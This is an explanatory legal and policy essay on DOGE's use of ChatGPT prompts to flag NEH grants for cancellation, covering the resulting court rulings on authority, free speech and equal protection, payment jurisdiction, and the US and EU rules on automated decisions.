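An agency can correct a faulty prompt and rerun its old files only if somebody notices the fault. Grantees are the most likely to notice, because they know what their projects are about. To get a wrong flag corrected, a grantee needs notice of the decision in time to respond, the actual reason for it, and the evidence the agency used. If a language model flagged the grant, that evidence is the prompt, the text the model received and its answer. The grantee's reply then has to reach a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision, and the correction has to come before the project collapses.

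If one of these is missing, the others may be useless. A grantee who receives a false reason will prepare the wrong defence, and a sympathetic reviewer who cannot change the outcome is of little help.

### What DOGE told the grantees

DOGE notified the NEH's grantees only on the day the cancellations took effect or shortly afterwards. In one version of the letter, which McMahon reproduced in full, DOGE said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the NEH was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. DOGE also cited an executive order about eliminating activities that the law does not require.

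The claim of non-compliance had no basis, because nobody had checked whether any recipient had broken the terms. A grantee who believed the letter would have gathered receipts and progress reports that were irrelevant to the decision.

Federal grant rules let recipients object to some terminations. DOGE wrote that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible, and invited only urgent questions, addressed to McDonald. But McDonald had already told Fox that the decision was DOGE's. Other NEH officials were frank with grantees who asked. Brett Bobley, the chief information officer, told one that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening", but the grantee still had nobody to appeal to.

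DOGE had a spreadsheet with a one-sentence reason for each flagged grant, so it could easily have sent each grantee its row and allowed two weeks for a reply. The University of Minnesota's library could have answered the sentence about flap books in one email. McDonald later testified that a cancelled Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall University was neither DEI nor wasteful. He did not know why DOGE had kept a project on the records of a council of Jewish federations, so a grantee could not have argued from similar cases.

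The University of California researchers also received form letters, but they got help from a court much sooner. They sued in June 2025, and on 23 June Judge Rita Lin ordered three agencies to restore the researchers' grants. The agencies' admissions about keywords came more than a year later. A court can therefore sometimes provide a remedy before anyone has established the real reason for a termination.

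NIH's December 2025 guidance improves on both cases because it requires staff to tie each objection to a published priority. ACF promises a final review by staff, but an applicant who does not know about a flag cannot respond to it.

### Twenty-seven documents

In May 2025, two groups of plaintiffs sued over the NEH cancellations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how US agencies make decisions, a court reviews the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The court judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency cannot defend the decision with new reasons later.

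The government produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. According to McMahon, they did not show how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria or what information those people looked at. They contained nothing about the word list or ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs asked for more records, but the government allegedly refused to search DOGE's at all, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. On 18 December 2025 the court ordered the government to comply. The government then missed a deadline, and on 13 February 2026 Judge McMahon wrote on the plaintiffs' next request, "Produce the documents now."

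The government eventually handed over about 3,700 more documents. Those documents and the officials' testimony showed how DOGE had chosen the grants. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

In July 2025, when the record was still thin, McMahon thought the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but not on their claim that DOGE lacked the power to cancel grants. Ten months later they won on that second claim too, largely because of emails and testimony that they had forced the government to produce. They also won on an added claim of discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics, based on the word list and ChatGPT's answers, which the government had also been forced to produce.

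Some evidence was permanently lost because McDonald had set messages on the app Signal to delete automatically. Cavanaugh had used Signal to send DOGE's leaders updates on cancelled grants. McMahon refused the plaintiffs' request for sanctions because they had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. Plaintiffs with weaker evidence would find this rule hard to meet, because they would have to show how messages they had never seen would have helped them.

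The government also objected to the plaintiffs publishing the officials' video testimony. McMahon first told the plaintiffs to withdraw the videos, then ruled on 23 March 2026 that they could republish them. According to the Clearinghouse, she reasoned that the testimony concerned public officials' conduct in office and that the government had not identified a specific, serious injury.

Few grantees could have fought for a year over documents that were worth more to them than the grant. Three scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, did most of the fighting. McMahon certified a class action, so the ruling also covers grantees who never sued.

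### The grounds of the May 2026 ruling

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants and that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The simplest issue is power, because Congress gave DOGE no role in the NEH's grants. It authorised the NEH's chair to make them after hearing from a council of private citizens, and it allowed penalties after an award if a recipient failed to fulfil the grant's purposes. In a separate dispute over access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". But Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled the chair, so McMahon treated the chair's name on the letters as a "fig leaf". A future administration could avoid this problem by having the chair actually make the decision.

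To decide the First Amendment claim, McMahon first had to determine whether the grants paid for the government's own speech or the grantees', because a government may choose its own message. She considered the programme's history, whom the public would take to be speaking, and how much control the NEH had over the work. Congress had founded the NEH to encourage "freedom of thought, imagination, and inquiry". Grantees own the copyright in their work, and the NEH requires a notice that the views expressed are not necessarily its own. She concluded that the speech was private, so the government could not withdraw the money out of dislike for the opinions expressed.

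McMahon treated DEI as an opinion, following an earlier appeals court ruling in the California researchers' case, which described it as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. The government conceded that it had cancelled grants over their "perceived relation to DEI". McMahon also held that the government could not cancel the remaining grants for being "Biden-era", which she considered a penalty for political association. Her ruling therefore also covered grants for which ChatGPT had answered "no".

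It is debatable whether DEI is a viewpoint. Fox's working definition, any project focused on a particular group, is closer to a subject than an opinion, and a government has more freedom to stop funding a subject than an opinion. But treating DEI as a subject strengthens the equal protection claim, because the subjects were races, religions and sexes.

For that claim, McMahon compared two grants for discussions with veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on Chinese American veterans, on the grounds that the project recognised their contributions, and no for one that served veterans in West Texas. The projects differ in other ways, but the stated reason for the yes was the veterans' ethnicity. The government must justify racial classifications under the strictest test in constitutional law. It argued that this test did not apply, and that it was pursuing merit and reducing waste. McMahon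 found no evidence that anyone had compared the projects' merit, and held that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test.

A higher court might ask whose equality was at stake, because the labels described a project's subject rather than the person holding the grant, and a white historian can hold a grant on Black history. McMahon did not discuss this difference. It does not affect the other two grounds.

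### "It was ChatGPT"

The government suggested that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers to justify its cancellations. She added that a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations cannot escape a penalty by blaming the software.

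Under McMahon's rule, AI classifications become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once the government adopts them in its official actions. Otherwise an agency could avoid responsibility for a decision by passing it through software that no one can sue. The rule also covers discrimination that nobody requested in the prompt. Fox testified that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race in what it labeled DEI, and McMahon counted this against the government.

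The rule may be less clear where officials actually check the answers. If a reviewer reads the whole file and reaches the same conclusion for a lawful reason, the agency can say it adopted the reviewer's judgment and not the software's output. To prove this, it would need a record of what the reviewer read and why they agreed, which the NEH case lacked.

### Why accuracy would not have saved the cancellations

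A perfect classifier would not have flagged the Albany house or the flap books, but DOGE would still have lacked the power to cancel grants and would still have punished opinions. DOGE could also have cancelled those two projects because they were "Biden-era" awards.

When the government opposed the class action, it argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether "DEI" was the right label. McMahon answered that the label's accuracy did not matter, because DOGE had marked each grant for cancellation as soon as the grant had the label.

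She relied on a 2016 Supreme Court decision, *Heffernan v. City of Paterson*. A police officer lost his position as a detective because his superiors mistakenly thought he was supporting a candidate for mayor, when he was collecting a campaign sign for his mother. The Court held that he could sue because his claim depended on the employer's reason for acting, even if the employer had the facts wrong. Under this rule, someone wrongly flagged for an opinion has the same protection as someone who holds it.

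A grantee is in a weaker position if the criterion was lawful, the right official applied it, and the only mistake was that the software misread the file. The grantee would naturally claim that the decision was arbitrary, which the Administrative Procedure Act prohibits. The plaintiffs in the NEH case made this claim, but McMahon did not decide it because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether a court like hers could hear it in a grant dispute. Even a grantee who can show a clear error may therefore have a harder time in court than one who can also challenge the criterion.

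### What a government may decline to fund

The government's claim that a president may set spending priorities has support in Supreme Court decisions. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court allowed the government to exclude abortion from the family planning methods it funded. In an earlier case, it held that Congress did not have to subsidise lobbying.

The government can also point to *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). Congress had told the NEA, the NEH's sister agency, to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when awarding grants. Karen Finley and three other performance artists challenged the clause as vague and as discrimination against their views. The Court upheld it by eight votes to one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that arts funding always involves judgments about content, and that imprecise standards do less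 harm when the government is a patron than when it regulates or punishes. In a separate opinion joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the clause did favour some viewpoints and that the government was entitled to do so when giving away money.

*Finley* helps explain why the phrase "equity-related" survived in the Fourth Circuit. But O'Connor was reviewing the clause in *Finley* as written, with no proof that the agency had used it against anyone. She warned that the case would be different if the agency used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured views, which McMahon thought DOGE had done.

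She distinguished the other decisions mainly because Congress had set the funding limits in those cases. Congress had set no limit on DEI at the NEH, and had asked the agency to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE was also withdrawing grants that the NEH had already awarded, whereas a new administration may choose its priorities for future grants.

The distinction between past and future grants gives less protection to new applicants, whom ACF's software reportedly also screens. McMahon insisted that even future priorities must not suppress ideas, but she did not have to define when they do. An agency that turns down an application can cite limited money and the merits of competing proposals, which makes an unlawful motive harder to prove. *Finley* is also a closer precedent for rejected applicants, because the artists in that case were applicants.

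### *Thakur* and the Supreme Court

The California researchers' case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 26 May 2026 the court held that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of their perceived viewpoints. It also reversed the part of Judge Lin's order based on the Administrative Procedure Act, saying those claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

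The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to The Dispute Index. The department argued that the First Amendment lets the government end competitive grants because of the viewpoints the research furthers. This is close to Scalia's position in *Finley*. The researchers replied that the government may not end grants on that basis once it has approved them.

The Court declined to hear the case on 16 November 2026, without an opinion or any noted dissent. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case, and they may decline for reasons unrelated to who is right. They may have declined this one because the Ninth Circuit had made only a preliminary ruling that the researchers would probably win. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) correctly describes the decision as a refusal to hear the case, but some headlines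 made it sound like a ruling on the policy, such as LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force in its own region. Judges elsewhere may find its reasoning persuasive, as McMahon did, but they do not have to follow it. The administration can ask the Supreme Court again after a final judgment. Lin had not yet ruled on the Energy Department's cancellations by state.

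### A ruling without a payment

Grantees who win in one court may have to seek their money in another. Under the Tucker Act, only the Court of Federal Claims can hear contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000, and the government argues that a lawsuit over a cancelled grant is a contract claim. That court can award money, but it cannot hear a First Amendment claim or order an agency to withdraw an unlawful decision.

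The Supreme Court partly accepted this argument in August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. A trial judge had struck down both NIH's guidance on which research to stop funding and the resulting grant cancellations. Four justices would have left the whole order in force while the government appealed, and four would have suspended all of it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, concluded that an ordinary federal court could probably review the guidance but not the cancellations, which belonged in the claims court. Grantees who want to challenge both may need to file two lawsuits, one after the other, because the claims court cannot hear a case while a suit based on the same facts is pending elsewhere.

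This was an emergency order, not a full decision, and McMahon read it narrowly. She held that the case was not about a contract, because the plaintiffs' rights came from the Constitution and they wanted her to declare the cancellations void. She also pointed out that if the case had to go to the claims court, no court could consider whether DOGE had violated the First Amendment.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and send every affected grantee written notice of her ruling. She also barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds or using the cancellations as a basis for giving the money to anyone else. For many grantees, the notice would have been the first official letter explaining why they had lost their money. However, McMahon stated that the order did not require immediate payment. If the agency still does not pay, a grantee may have to sue in the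 claims court.

A second lawsuit is hardly worthwhile for a small grant, such as the $10,000 still owed to the writer William Goldstein for a biography of the AIDS activist Larry Kramer. Time is also a problem, because the grant periods of at least five of the seven individual plaintiffs had ended before McMahon ruled. She had suspended the cancellations in July 2025, also without ordering payment, and found in May 2026 that the grantees still did not have their grants.

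Other courts have also separated the cancellation from the money. Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026) describes an August 2026 ruling against the freezing of thousands of environmental and infrastructure grants, in which the judges said they could not force agencies to pay. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers also focused on jurisdiction in the Harvard appeal in October. An appeals court that accepts this argument can rule for the government without deciding whether the government's reasons were lawful.

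Agencies often pay after losing or settling a lawsuit, as the thousands of restored NIH grants show. But even then, whether a grantee gets the money depends partly on the agency's cooperation.

### Rules on automated decisions

Courts applied general constitutional law in these cases. Some governments also have rules for decisions that involve software, which address notice, explanation and review more directly.

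In the United States, the main rule is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, the day after Fox sent most of the letters. It covers "high-impact" AI, a label that HHS did not give its grant screen. Agencies must test such systems, train the people who oversee them, and give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration that also required agencies to notify people whom an AI system had harmed. The new memo does not, and people who do not know about a flag are unlikely to appeal it. Because the memo is an instruction to agencies, grantees generally cannot enforce it in court.

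Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception applies, the person can usually still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to argue that a decision is not "solely" automated because an official signed it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gave a woman a poor score, after which she failed to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Fox's description of ChatGPT as an "intermediary step" is much the same argument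 as SCHUFA's. A court applying the SCHUFA test would ask how often officials departed from ChatGPT's answers, and the government had no example to offer in the NEH case.

In a 2025 case about another credit-scoring company, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. For a language model, an adequate explanation would probably include the prompt's definition of the category, or state that the prompt did not define it.

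The EU's AI Act takes a third approach by listing high-risk uses, which include deciding on welfare benefits, university admissions and visa applications. Public bodies that use a listed system must tell the people affected, who can ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision. Research and arts grants are not on the list. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses.

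| | M-25-21 | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | An automated decision about an individual has legal or similar effects | The use is on the high-risk list |
| What the person gets | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest | Notice and an explanation |
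| Would it cover a prompt like Fox's? | Probably, if the agency accepts that the answers were a principal basis | For individual scholars, but not for museums or universities | No, because grants are not on the list |

Agencies can avoid some of these duties by describing the software's role as minor, as HHS could do with its grant screen under the US memo. The AI Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, unless they profile individuals. The SCHUFA test is the hardest to avoid, because a court looks at how the decision-maker used the score.

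All three sets of rules are mainly about procedure. An agency could announce a political criterion, explain each flag, hear every appeal and still punish people for their opinions. The GDPR partly restricts the criterion itself. Automated decisions covered by Article 22 may not be based on data that reveal a person's political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the decision-maker must protect the person's rights. A government could still try to pass such a law, but it would have to state the public interest openly and defend the law in court.
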